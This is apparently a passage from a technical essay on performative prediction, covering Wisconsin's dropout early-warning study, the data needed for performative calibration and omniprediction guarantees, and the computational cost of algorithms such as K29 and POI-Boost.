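In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It uses more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance and family income. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied its forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils whose later graduation records were available.

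The system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. But its scores were not calibrated, because pupils consistently graduated more often than predicted.

An error in this direction could arise because warnings led to effective help or because the model was too pessimistic, and comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot separate the two explanations. The size of the error suggests that pessimism was the main cause. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time, and this 45-point gap is far larger than any effect of the labels that the study found.

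The comparison did show that an 80% graduation rate among non-White pupils corresponded to a score of about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues recommend fixing such disparities in training and point to work on multicalibration.

### Did the high-risk label help?

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings changed anything by using a regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The system adds a margin for error, usually about 0.03, to each pupil's score and labels the pupil high risk if the total is below 0.785. Two pupils with totals of 0.784 and 0.786 are almost alike, but only the first gets the high-risk label. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label is the likely reason.

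The researchers took pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. Pupils on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds, and there was no sign that anyone had manipulated the scores.

| Change of label | Pupils | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
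| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are compatible with no effect, or with a small negative one. The estimate is also sensitive to how many pupils the comparison includes. It rises to 5.7 points when the distance from the cut-off is halved and falls to 2.4 when it is doubled, and both intervals still include zero.

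In a second check, adding the system's predictions to the pupils' features did not make graduation easier to predict, though one would expect it to if the predictions affected graduation. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the check relies on pupils with the same features receiving different predictions, and the predictions varied only slightly as the department retrained the model each year.

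The estimates also apply only to pupils near a cut-off, in districts that logged in to see the scores at least once a year. They compare pupils given one label with pupils given another, so they can't show what would have happened without the system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state never systematically recorded the help that pupils received, so nobody knows what schools did in response.

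That missing record limits any attempt to model outcomes under each decision. The Wisconsin data allow a rough estimate of outcomes under each label near the cut-offs, but they provide very little elsewhere, because pupils with very low scores always get the high-risk label. The data can't show how providing a tutor changes outcomes, because they don't record those decisions.

### Better forecasts, same number of graduates

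Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual forecasts. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. They used each model to select the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk, matching the share that the state labels high risk. The graduation rate was 61% in the group selected with the full model and 68% in the group selected with the school and district model.

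The full model was better at finding future dropouts. But if help adds five percentage points to the chance of graduating for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, then helping the pupils picked by either model would produce roughly 360 more graduates in a grade of about 65,000. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the state's main difficulty is finding help that works, since identifying the pupils who need it is fairly easy. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

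The simpler model has the drawback of missing struggling pupils in successful districts. The argument also depends on help working equally well in both groups, which the study did not test directly. In the radiotherapy example, by contrast, only the patients with the worse forecasts benefit. A patient's or pupil's risk does not show how far help would change it.

### Trials and later evaluations

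Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model does good by randomly choosing which caregivers have access to it and comparing the outcomes of all their patients. Education researchers had already run trials of this kind. In 2014 the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to use an early warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but that the system had no effect on the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions and low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow most pupils to graduation.

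Recent work on universities relies mostly on weaker comparisons. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) cites an evaluation that compared matched students and found that an early-alert programme improved performance in the short term. It adds that universities often can't assign such support at random. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) simulates support policies using records in which no one intervened, and states that the results are not estimates of cause and effect.

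*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems that a large healthcare organization had put into routine use. Calibration deteriorated in all four, often before any detectable change in how well they ranked patients. The deterioration was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as late or missing data, than with changes in the patients. The study did not measure patients' outcomes, so it can't show whether any of the systems helped or harmed patients.

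Successful treatment complicates this kind of monitoring. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. The more infections the drugs prevent, the less accurate the model appears. One remedy is to withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on them, but those patients may miss care they need.

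### Certifying forecasts, not policies

A defender of outcome tests can reply that the tests were meant to certify forecasts, not the policies based on them. Perdomo likewise separates the accuracy of a forecast from the choice of what to aim for. After retraining, the forecast of 0.30 is accurate for patients with fast-growing tumours at this hospital. A misleading number would help them only if it happened to get them treated. And in Wisconsin, comparing scores with outcomes showed that a ranking put some pupils behind others at the same risk.

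The reply correctly describes what the tests are meant to show, but it doesn't justify how institutions use accuracy. van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. When a fixed threshold determines treatment from each forecast, approving the model for its predictive performance also approves the treatment policy. A certificate of accuracy should therefore state which policy was in force, and justifying that policy requires separate evidence about patients' outcomes.

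A model of survival under each treatment would provide that evidence for the radiotherapy decision. Suppose the hospital considers the side effects of one course of radiotherapy a tenth as bad as a death. Using the four survival rates, it would treat only fast-growing tumours. It would give as many courses as under the harmful rule, but 120 of the 200 patients would survive instead of 100.

The hospital's own records don't contain all four survival rates. While it treated everyone, it had no rates for untreated patients. Under the new rule it sees that 30% of untreated patients with fast-growing tumours survive, but it might blame the fall from 50% on something else that changed at the same time. It has never left a slow-growing tumour untreated, so it can't learn from its records that radiotherapy doesn't help those patients.

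## What the guarantees cost in data

The two alternatives to minimizing loss need different data. A developer can make published forecasts calibrated by observing only the outcomes that follow them. To choose between decisions, the developer needs a good enough model of how outcomes respond to them, which also requires observing what happens after decisions that may turn out to be bad.

### Outcomes after published forecasts

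Perdomo bounds the error of a performatively calibrated predictor, on every test at once, by

Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n).

Here n is the number of training cases, |C| is the number of tests, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and Regret(n) is the most the online algorithm's errors can add up to on any test. For K29, the algorithm that corrects for its own past errors, Regret(n) is √(|C|n).

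Suppose a developer has 1,000 tests and 100,000 cases, and sets δ at 0.05. The first term is √(1,000/100,000) = 0.10. The second is 4√((6.91 + 3.00)/100,000), or about 0.04, so the bound is about 0.14.

This guarantee is weak because a group's average error counts only in proportion to the group's size. In a group that makes up a fifth of the population, forecasts could be off by 70 percentage points on average without exceeding the bound. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes about 780,000 cases, and lowering it to 0.01 takes almost 20 million.

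Most of the 0.14 comes from K29, whose regret grows with the number of tests and not just with its logarithm. For tests that are linear in the features, K29's regret is at most √(2n), and the bound for 1,000 such tests falls to about 0.044. Richer tests can raise the bound. If the tests may combine any two of 20 yes-or-no features, the regret term alone is 0.63 with 100,000 cases. A better online algorithm would lower these figures.

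In general, no algorithm can make the error shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Suppose forecasts don't affect outcomes and the only test compares the average forecast with the average outcome. The developer's task then amounts to estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, and halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

Perdomo's method requires no deliberate experiment, but people see the forecasts it publishes during training. For the bank with two accurate forecasts, K29 with a single test published a forecast of 1 in about 94% of rounds, and depositors ran in each of those rounds.

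### Evaluating rules that nobody has used

A performative omnipredictor has to predict the expected loss R(h) of letting each benchmark rule h make the decisions. Kim and Perdomo estimate these losses from a single experiment with random decisions, because deploying the rules one after another would take far too many cases. They reweight the results by inverse-propensity scoring, a standard method. A propensity is the probability that a case receives a particular decision.

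Suppose there are k possible decisions, and each case receives a decision D chosen uniformly at random. To evaluate h, the developer keeps the loss when D happens to equal h(x) and counts it as zero otherwise. For a case with features x,

E[ℓ(x, D, y)·1{D = h(x)}] = (1/k)·E[ℓ(x, h(x), y)].

This is because D equals h(x) with probability 1/k. When it does, the outcome has probability p*(x, h(x)), exactly as if h had made the decision. Multiplying by k and averaging over all cases gives

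R(h) = k·E[ℓ(x, D, y)·1{D = h(x)}].

Suppose the lender contacts 1,000 customers, tossing a coin to choose between a phone call and a letter for each one. About 500 of them get the method they prefer, and 100 of those don't renew. Under the loss 1 − y, the estimated loss of always using the preferred method is 2 × 100/1,000 = 0.2. Of the other 500, about 400 don't renew, so the estimated loss of always using the opposite method is 0.8. Both estimates are correct, although the lender has never used either rule.

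One dataset can serve a very large number of rules. Kim and Perdomo prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are within ε of the truth if the number of cases is at least

2ℓmax²k²·log(2|H||L|/δ)/ε²,

where |H| is the number of benchmark rules, |L| the number of losses and ℓmax the highest possible loss. Take two decisions, a million rules, ten losses, ℓmax = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05. The logarithm is about 19.8, and the bound is about 63,000 cases. With a billion rules it would be about 85,000. Deploying each of the million rules separately would take some 4,000 cases per rule, or four billion in total.

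These figures are conservative. Kim and Perdomo use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a bound only a quarter as large as theirs, or about 16,000 cases, because losses can't be negative.

The number of decisions matters much more than the number of rules. Going from two decisions to ten makes the bound 25 times higher, at about 1.6 million cases. Only a tenth of the cases match any given rule, and each match counts ten times, which makes the estimate noisier. The bound grows with the square of the number of decisions, which overstates this effect. The weighted loss is zero in nine cases out of ten, so its variance is only about ten times that of an ordinary loss. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance and lowers the requirement to about 160,000 cases. Kim and Perdomo say they chose the simplest analysis and that sharper bounds are possible.

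### Why the model's own rules need unused data

POI-Boost, the algorithm that audits and corrects the model, can reuse the same estimates of R(h) in every round because the benchmark rules stay fixed during training. The model's predicted losses change, but the developer can recompute them by simulating outcomes, which requires only the features of new cases.

Performative decision OI needs more data because it concerns the rules derived from the model. These rules change with the model, which depends on the data from earlier audits. The bound above holds for rules fixed before anyone sees the data, but a rule built from the data can look much better on that data than it really is.

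As an extreme example, suppose half of all customers renew and half don't, whatever the lender does. After the experiment, someone writes a rule that assigns each customer who renewed the method they received in the experiment, and every other customer the opposite method. Only customers who renewed match the rule, so its estimated loss is zero, but its real loss is 0.5. POI-Boost doesn't memorize customers in this way, but a guarantee has to exclude milder versions of the same error.

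Kim and Perdomo therefore use a new dataset for each audit of the derived rules. Each audit needs a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², and training can take up to kℓmax²/ε² rounds, so the total grows as 1/ε⁴. The worked example has at most 800 rounds of about 40,000 cases each, or about 32 million cases. This is a worst case, and training may stop much sooner. The developer can also run one large trial and divide the data among the rounds.

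| Guarantee, with ε = δ = 0.05 | What the developer must observe | Cases by the published bounds | Growth as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative calibration, 1,000 tests, using K29 | Outcomes after its own forecasts | 780,000 | 1/ε² |
| Performative OI, a million rules and ten losses | Outcomes after random decisions | 63,000 | 1/ε² |
| Performative decision OI, ten losses | Unused outcomes after random decisions in each round | Up to 32 million | 1/ε⁴ |

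The table shows that the number of cases may be a smaller obstacle to modelling the response than the requirement that someone choose the decisions at random. Because the tolerances measure different things, the table doesn't show whether one guarantee needs less data than another for the same purpose.

### The price of randomizing

If a developer ran the two-decision audit on 63,000 banks like the one with two accurate forecasts, the audit would randomly give half of them a forecast of 0.98. About 21,500 more banks would fail than if all had received 0.30.

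A developer who knew that the banks were identical could run a far smaller trial. If the loss counts failures, the developer can choose the better forecast by estimating each failure rate to within 0.34. By Hoeffding's inequality, 19 banks per forecast are enough to do this with 95% confidence. The larger trial is needed to compare a million rules across many kinds of bank to within 0.05. But even the smaller trial would cause about 13 banks to fail that would otherwise have survived.

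Making the harmful decision rare doesn't help much. Kim and Perdomo note that the decisions need not be equally likely, as long as the developer knows the probabilities and none of them is zero. But to estimate the failure rate after a forecast of 0.98 accurately, about the same number of banks must receive that forecast whether it goes to half of all banks or one in twenty, so issuing it less often only spreads the failures over a longer trial.

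A better option is to leave the decision off the list. If nobody would ever publish 0.98, nobody needs to know its precise effect, and the guarantee applies to the remaining decisions. This works when people already have good reason to think a decision is harmful. It doesn't help a hospital that wants to know whether patients with slow-growing tumours need radiotherapy, because withholding radiotherapy is the decision it needs to evaluate.

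Random decisions are easier to defend when there isn't enough help for everyone. A school district with tutors for half of its struggling pupils has to choose among them somehow, and a lottery would also show how much the tutors help. Other institutions have less freedom to randomize. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) points out that a lender would have to assign interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment, and that lending regulations don't allow this. A company may also refuse to randomize because random predictions make its service worse.

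Some predictors are already random, for example because the developer adds noise to protect people's privacy. In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, even a small amount of noise was enough to learn the effect of predictions. The simulated response was linear in the prediction, so small changes revealed the effect of large ones. But in the bank example, small changes around a forecast of 0.30 would never take it past the alarm level of 0.5, so no one could learn from the data that a run was possible.

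### When existing records are enough

An institution with records of features, forecasts and outcomes could train a model that treats the old forecast as one more feature, then change that input to estimate how the outcome would respond. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this "predicting from predictions" and ask when it gives the right answer.

In general, a deployed predictor's records are not enough to learn how its forecasts affect outcomes. Most deployed predictors are deterministic, so cases with the same features always received the same forecast. Suppose a predictor always publishes p = x, where x is a feature of the case, and the event then happens with probability x. The forecasts may have no effect, with x alone determining the probability, or people may do exactly what the forecast predicts. The records would look the same either way, so collecting more of them would not help.

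Adding the forecast as a feature can increase a model's errors. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated responses to forecasts using American census data on income. When the forecasts came from a deterministic linear predictor, the fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast. After they switched to a different predictor, this model made larger errors than one that ignored forecasts.

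They identify three situations in which records are enough:

- **Random predictions.** If every forecast of interest had some chance of being issued to each kind of case, the records identify its effect, whatever form the response takes.
- **Predictors more complicated than the world.** Suppose the average outcome is αx + βp and the deployed predictor is p = γx² + ξx. If γ isn't zero, any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecast, so its size reveals β. If γ is zero, the records reveal only the sum α + βξ.
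- **Predictions with a few possible values.** The developer can then compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, as the study of Wisconsin's risk labels did.

The last two require the forecast to have the same effect on everyone, so that its effect adds to that of the features. For complicated predictors, the added effect must also be linear. Without this assumption, comparing cases at a cut-off shows the effect only for people near it.

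The assumption fails in two of the cases so far. Radiotherapy helped only the patients with fast-growing tumours. In the lender example, a phone call makes half the customers more likely to renew and the other half less likely, by the same amount. A model that only added the two effects would predict that the choice of method made no difference.

All three approaches also require stored forecasts, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that benchmark datasets rarely include. Storing each forecast, and ideally the probability with which the system issued it, costs little compared with running a trial.

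Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the difficulty of identifying these effects an important obstacle in practice. They note that Kim and Perdomo's conditions don't require full knowledge of the response, because the model only has to predict the losses of certain rules. But a developer still can't estimate a rule's loss from records if the rule makes decisions that never appear in them. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn performative omnipredictors from existing records.

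### Prediction sets and the strength of feedback

None of these sample bounds depends on how strongly people react, but the strength of the reaction is decisive for a different goal, considered in a recent result.

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study predictors that output a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability. The set should contain the actual outcome in, say, 90% of cases. Conformal prediction achieves this by scoring how badly each possible outcome fits the model, then choosing a cut-off on held-out data so that about 90% of the actual outcomes fall inside their predicted sets. The usual guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Mahrous and Di Pietro ask for 90% coverage on the data that a performatively stable predictor produces, because companies often retrain their models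 until the models stop changing.

The feedback measure L limits how much a change in the predictor can change the data. If two predictors are a distance d apart, the probability of any event differs by at most Ld between the distributions they produce. For a single published probability, raising the forecast by one percentage point changes the true probability by at most L percentage points.

When L is below 1, the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − L)². Compared with no feedback, that is 4 times as many cases at L = 0.5 and 100 times as many at L = 0.9. This is because feedback magnifies small differences. Suppose the event's probability after a forecast p is either 0.04 + 0.9p or 0.05 + 0.9p. The two responses differ by one percentage point at every forecast, but their accurate forecasts are 0.4 and 0.5, ten points apart. To locate the accurate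 forecast to within ε, the developer must therefore measure the response to within (1 − L)ε, which takes on the order of 1/((1 − L)²ε²) cases.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also show that retraining followed by a fresh calibration step achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge. In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, bringing undercoverage below two percentage points took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 cases, or about 200 without feedback and 525 at L = 0.5.

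When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the required coverage and sets that sometimes exclude an outcome. The proof compares two populations. In the first, the event's probability is the forecast plus 0.0001, up to a maximum of 0.9999. In the second, it is the forecast minus 0.0001, down to a minimum of 0.0001. After a forecast of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.5001 and 0.4999, which a developer can't reliably tell apart with a thousand cases. But the only stable forecast is 0.9999 in the first population and 0.0001 in the second, so a set that excludes either outcome will almost always be wrong in one of them. The same argument applies to any number of cases if the gap between forecast and probability is small enough.

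Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts are achievable however strongly people react, and the two results are compatible. In both of these populations, every possible forecast is accurate to within 0.0001, so a forecaster who publishes 0.5 passes any reasonable calibration test without knowing which population it is. The forecaster can't locate the exact fixed point, but calibration doesn't require that. Mahrous and Di Pietro add that calibration is a property of probabilities, while a useful prediction set has to rule out some outcome. An accurate forecast of 0.5 gives no grounds for ruling out either one.

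The impossible task may also matter less in practice than it sounds. Starting from 0.5, retraining would move the forecast by only 0.0001 per round, even with unlimited data, and take about 5,000 rounds to reach the stable forecast, so a company that retrains once a month would have no reason to care about coverage there.

The threshold at 1 is also a worst case over all responses of a given strength. L measures only how strong a reaction is, not whether it reinforces or opposes the forecast. If the probability is a − Lp, the accurate forecast is a/(1 + L), and feedback shrinks small differences instead of magnifying them. Retraining failed for the election forecast near 0.794 because the slope there was about −1.06, but a forecaster could still converge on 0.794 by checking whether the favourite won more or less often than predicted.

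Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot deployments before collecting data on a large scale. If L is 1 or more, they advise limiting how strongly the predictor influences decisions, since a larger sample won't solve the problem.

### What the same goals cost without feedback

Researchers have recently determined how much data several of these guarantees need in the static case, where forecasts don't affect outcomes. These results provide a baseline for measuring how much extra data is needed when forecasts do affect outcomes.

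*Omnipredictors* and the work that followed it suggested that serving many losses at once required a lot of data, with one bound growing as 1/ε¹⁰. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) reduced this to about 1/ε², essentially what minimizing a single loss requires. It replaced full calibration with a weaker condition, whose tests depend only on whether a forecast is above or below some threshold. This is enough because decisions depend on the forecast in a similar way. The market trader, for instance, only needs to know whether the chance of rain is above 0.4.

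According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ cases when the number of groups grows with 1/ε, while ordinary calibration takes only 1/ε². Ordinary calibration takes fewer because a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency achieves it. For multicalibration, the forecasts have to vary, and the total error across forecast values must stay small. With about 1/ε possible values, and an error in either direction at each, there are about 2^(1/ε) combinations to test. Noarov and Roth show that passing a finite list of tests takes a number of cases proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, divided by ε². The logarithm here is about 1/ε, so the number of cases is about 1/ε³.

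Calibrated multiaccuracy, which is enough for many omnipredictors, needs an amount of data in between. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) found the exact rates and showed that randomized predictors need less data than deterministic ones. The table gives the rates for moderately large collections of groups or tests, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Static guarantee | Cases needed | Increase when ε is halved |
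|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction, or OI for a finite list of tests | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized | 1/ε^(5/2) | 5.7 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic | 1/ε^(8/3) | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration, randomized or deterministic | 1/ε³ | 8 times |

The lower bounds on the number of cases also apply when forecasts influence outcomes, because a method must also handle populations that ignore the forecasts. Performative multicalibration, measured in the same way, therefore requires at least about 1/ε³ cases in general.

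The static algorithms don't carry over so easily. Noarov and Roth were the first to reach the 1/ε³ rate for multicalibration with a deterministic predictor. Earlier deterministic methods needed about 1/ε⁶. Their method estimates the average outcome for each common kind of case and narrows the range of possible forecasts around it. Under feedback, that average depends on what the forecaster publishes, so there is no single value to estimate. For the bank that the government rescues, no deterministic forecast is accurate, however much data the developer has.

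## What the guarantees cost in computation

Comparing many more rules takes little extra data, but it can take far more computing time. Suppose a school district records 40 yes-or-no facts about each pupil. Each benchmark rule provides a tutor to every pupil for whom at least one fact in a given subset is true. There are 2^40 such rules, about a trillion. With ten losses and ε = δ = 0.05, the published bound for random decisions requires data on about 108,000 pupils to evaluate all the rules. Applying every rule to every pupil for a single loss would take nearly four years on a computer that works out a billion decisions per second. With 60 facts, the district would need about 40% more data and over a million times as much computing time.

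A practical algorithm therefore has to find the rules that matter without trying them all. POI-Boost and the similar method for ordinary outcome indistinguishability do this search in their audit step. The corrections after each audit are simple arithmetic.

### Auditing is a learning problem

When forecasts don't affect outcomes, an auditor looks for a test c for which E[c(x)(y − f(x))] exceeds ε. The difference y − f(x) is the predictor's error on one case, so the auditor is looking for a pattern in the errors, which is a learning problem.

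Auditing can also be as hard as learning. Suppose f always forecasts 0.5 and every test c returns +1 or −1, read as a guess that the event will or won't happen. Then c(x)(y − 0.5) is one half when the guess is right and minus one half when it is wrong, so f fails the test exactly when more than a fraction 0.5 + ε of the guesses are right. Auditing f therefore means finding a rule in the class that beats chance by that margin, if there is one, which is a hard learning problem for some classes.

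Kim and Perdomo turn performative auditing into cost-sensitive classification, a standard problem in supervised learning. The learner receives cases with a cost attached to each possible label, and looks for a rule whose labels have a low average cost. Here the labels are the decisions. For each loss ℓ, the developer takes cases from a randomized trial, each with a decision D and an outcome y, and goes through these steps:

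1. Simulate an outcome ỹ for each case, using the model's probability p(x, D).
2. Set the cost of D to ℓ(x, D, ỹ) − ℓ(x, D, y), and the cost of every other decision to zero.
3. Ask the learner for a rule with a low average cost.
4. Reverse the sign of every cost and ask again.

With k decisions, a rule h agrees with the trial's decision in one case out of k, so its expected cost is (M(h) − R(h))/k, where M(h) − R(h) is the model's error about the rule's loss. The first run finds rules whose loss the model underestimates, and the second finds rules whose loss it overestimates. In the lender example, the starting model predicts a renewal probability of 0.5 everywhere. For the sales manager's loss, the first run returns the rule that uses the method each customer dislikes, and the second returns the rule that uses the preferred method. Both have an average cost of −0.15, half the model's error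 of 0.3 in size.

The search uses only the fixed data from the trial, so it is an ordinary learning problem even though decisions affect outcomes.

Cost-sensitive classification is hard in the worst case, but Kim and Perdomo say that practitioners can often solve it effectively, and software for it exists. They therefore count how often POI-Boost calls a learner for this problem. If some rule has an average cost of −ρ or less, the learner must return one with an average cost of −ρ/2 or less, which need not be the best rule.

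Learners that work well in practice lack even this guarantee. If the learner fails to find a large error, POI-Boost stops too early, and the model's predictions for a benchmark rule may still be off by more than ε. A developer who relies on such a learner can claim only that a good search found no violation.

### POI-Boost's running time

Each round of POI-Boost calls the learner twice for every loss, and there are at most kℓmax²/ε² rounds. With ten losses, two decisions, ℓmax = 1 and ε = 0.05, there are at most 800 rounds of 20 calls, or 16,000 calls. The rules derived from the model need no search, because there is only one for each loss, and the developer only has to estimate that rule's loss from the trial data.

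If the learner's running time is polynomial in the logarithm of the number of rules, POI-Boost's total running time is too. The total also grows linearly with the number of losses, apart from logarithmic factors. A developer may therefore be able to handle exponentially many rules, but only a moderate number of losses.

Protecting against changes in the population uses up part of this allowance, because the developer has to audit every loss under every set of weights. With 100 possible populations, there are 100 times as many losses to audit. Large weights also raise ℓmax, and with it the bound on the number of rounds. In the lender example, the largest weight was 1.6, which raises that bound by a factor of about 2.6. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to handle exponentially many populations.

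For losses that depend only on the decision and the outcome, multiaccuracy removes most of this computation. Its condition doesn't depend on the loss, so auditing the benchmark rules takes 2k calls per round, or four for the lender, however many objectives the managers might have. The model's own rules still depend on the loss.

### A model that calls itself

The developer has to find corrections and also store them in a form that a program can evaluate quickly. POI-Boost's final model is a starting value of 0.5 followed by a list of corrections. Some corrections use the decision rule derived from an earlier version of the model, and applying that rule requires the earlier version's probability for every decision.

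Suppose the program computes p(x, d) for one decision at a time. To apply the last correction, it calls the previous version of the model k times. Each of those calls makes k calls to the version before it, and so on back to the start. After t corrections of this kind, a single customer requires about k^t calls, or about 10^15 with two decisions and 50 corrections.

Kim and Perdomo avoid this by computing the probabilities for all decisions together. For the lender, the program starts with the pair (0.5, 0.5) and applies the corrections in order, each to the result of the previous one. Whenever it needs a derived rule's decision, it already has the two probabilities. With 50 corrections, the program makes 50 updates to one pair of numbers.

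They prove that the resulting model has a circuit size of at most

(ℓmax²/ε²) × a polynomial in s and k.

Circuit size is the number of elementary operations in a computation, and s is the largest size needed to compute any of the losses or benchmark rules. The true response p* doesn't appear in the bound.

### Auditors who can query the predictor

The same recursion appears in ordinary outcome indistinguishability when auditors may query the predictor, and there it is much harder to avoid. Dwork and colleagues give these sizes for a predictor that passes every test of size s to within ε:

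| What a test may use | Size of the predictor |
|---|---|
| The case and the outcome, with or without the forecast | O(s/ε²) |
| Up to q queries to the predictor as well | s·q^O(1/ε²) |

In the first row, the predictor is a sum of at most about 1/ε² corrections, each containing a copy of one test. In the second row, each copy makes queries that the previous version of the predictor must answer, and each answer may require running an earlier test with q queries of its own. At ε = 0.05 the method may need 100 corrections, which could mean about 2^100, or 10^30, evaluations with two queries per test.

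Computing all the answers together doesn't help, because a test may query any patient and choose each query after receiving the previous answer. POI-Boost avoids this problem because its derived rules need only k probabilities, all for the same case.

If a patient's file has b bits and the tests have size polynomial in b, the predictor has size b^O(1/ε²), where ε is the tolerance. This is polynomial in b for any fixed ε, but halving ε quadruples the bound on the exponent.

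Dwork and colleagues prove, under assumptions they call plausible, that when tests can query the predictor or read its code, the predictor's size can't always be polynomial in both the size of the tests and 1/ε. One assumption concerns the difficulty of counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all linked to each other. Another is BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems that need only a moderate amount of memory can't be solved by any fast program, even one that makes random choices.

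These limits also apply to any version of the same guarantees that allows outcomes to respond to forecasts, because that version must also hold when people ignore the forecasts. They don't affect Kim and Perdomo's two conditions, whose tests use only the case, the decision and the outcome.

### Calibrating the decisions instead of the forecasts

Multiaccuracy covers only the benchmark rules. Calibration is the static counterpart for the model's own rules, and it is checked on the cases that share each forecast value.

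In the performative case, the best decision depends on a list of probabilities, one for each decision. Full calibration would mean checking the cases that share the same list. If each probability can take 20 values, two decisions give 400 possible lists and ten decisions give about 10 trillion, so almost all of those lists would have no cases to check.

Kim and Perdomo propose decision calibration, which they adapted from work on forecasts with many possible outcomes. For every loss that depends only on the decision and the outcome, and for every decision d, it requires

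|E[(p(x, d) − p*(x, d))·1{f(x) = d}]| ≤ ε,

where f is the rule derived from the model for that loss. For example, if the sales manager's derived rule is to phone 600 of 1,000 customers, the model has to be about right on average about how many of those 600 will renew. It doesn't have to be right separately for each pair of predicted probabilities. Each loss requires only k checks.

Together, multiaccuracy and decision calibration make the model a performative omnipredictor for all these losses. The published error bound of 4ε is correct for two decisions, but the same argument gives 2kε for k decisions.

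The unsolved problem is how to audit for decision calibration efficiently. There are infinitely many losses, each with its own derived rule. A loss of this kind consists of 2k numbers, one for each combination of decision and outcome, so the obvious method is to try a grid of values for each number. The table shows how the work grows with k when the grid has 20 values per number.

| Decisions | Lists of probabilities to check for full calibration | Losses to try for decision calibration |
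|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 10 trillion |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 10^26 |

When there are many decisions, the obvious audit of decision calibration takes even longer than going through every list. But each check covers a reasonable number of cases, and once the developer has found a violation, the model only has to store the 2k numbers and the decision concerned to correct it. Kim and Perdomo conclude that a small performative omnipredictor exists for all bounded losses of this kind, with a size polynomial in s and k, divided by ε². They leave open whether anyone can find it without a search exponential in k.

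### K29 and its long memory

A forecaster who only wants published forecasts to be calibrated needs less computation. In round t, K29 compares the present case with all t − 1 earlier ones. With |C| tests, each comparison takes about |C| operations, so Perdomo gives a running time of about t·|C| for the round and O(n²|C|) for a batch version trained on n cases. More generally, if an online algorithm takes time(n) in its last and slowest round, the batch version takes O(n·time(n)).

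With 1,000 tests and 100,000 cases, the comparisons add up to about 5 trillion operations for each step of K29's search for a suitable forecast. For a finite list of tests, a developer can avoid most of this work by rearranging the sum. K29's betting function Sₜ(p) equals

c₁(xₜ, p)E₁ + … + cₘ(xₜ, p)Eₘ,

where Eⱼ is the total error so far on test j. The program can update these m totals after each outcome and never look at the old cases again. The work for each step of the search then falls to about 100 million operations over the whole run. This shortcut is unavailable for some infinite collections of tests, where K29 does have to go back through the past.

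### What the 2026 reduction improves

K29 and its relatives each came with their own proof. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, replace these with one recipe that works with any no-regret learner. In each round:

1. The forecaster observes the features xₜ.
2. The learner chooses a test hₜ, which may be a weighted average of tests in the collection.
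3. The forecaster chooses a distribution over forecasts p such that the expected value of hₜ(xₜ, p)(y − p) is at most εₜ, whatever the outcome y.
4. After the outcome, the learner scores every test by its expected error in that round.

In the proof, the third instruction keeps the total error on the learner's chosen tests below the sum of the εₜ. The total error on any single test exceeds this by at most the learner's regret, which is small. In the gambling story behind defensive forecasting, the learner plays Skeptic. The forecaster sets prices at which Skeptic can't gain, and low regret means that no fixed betting strategy would have gained much either.

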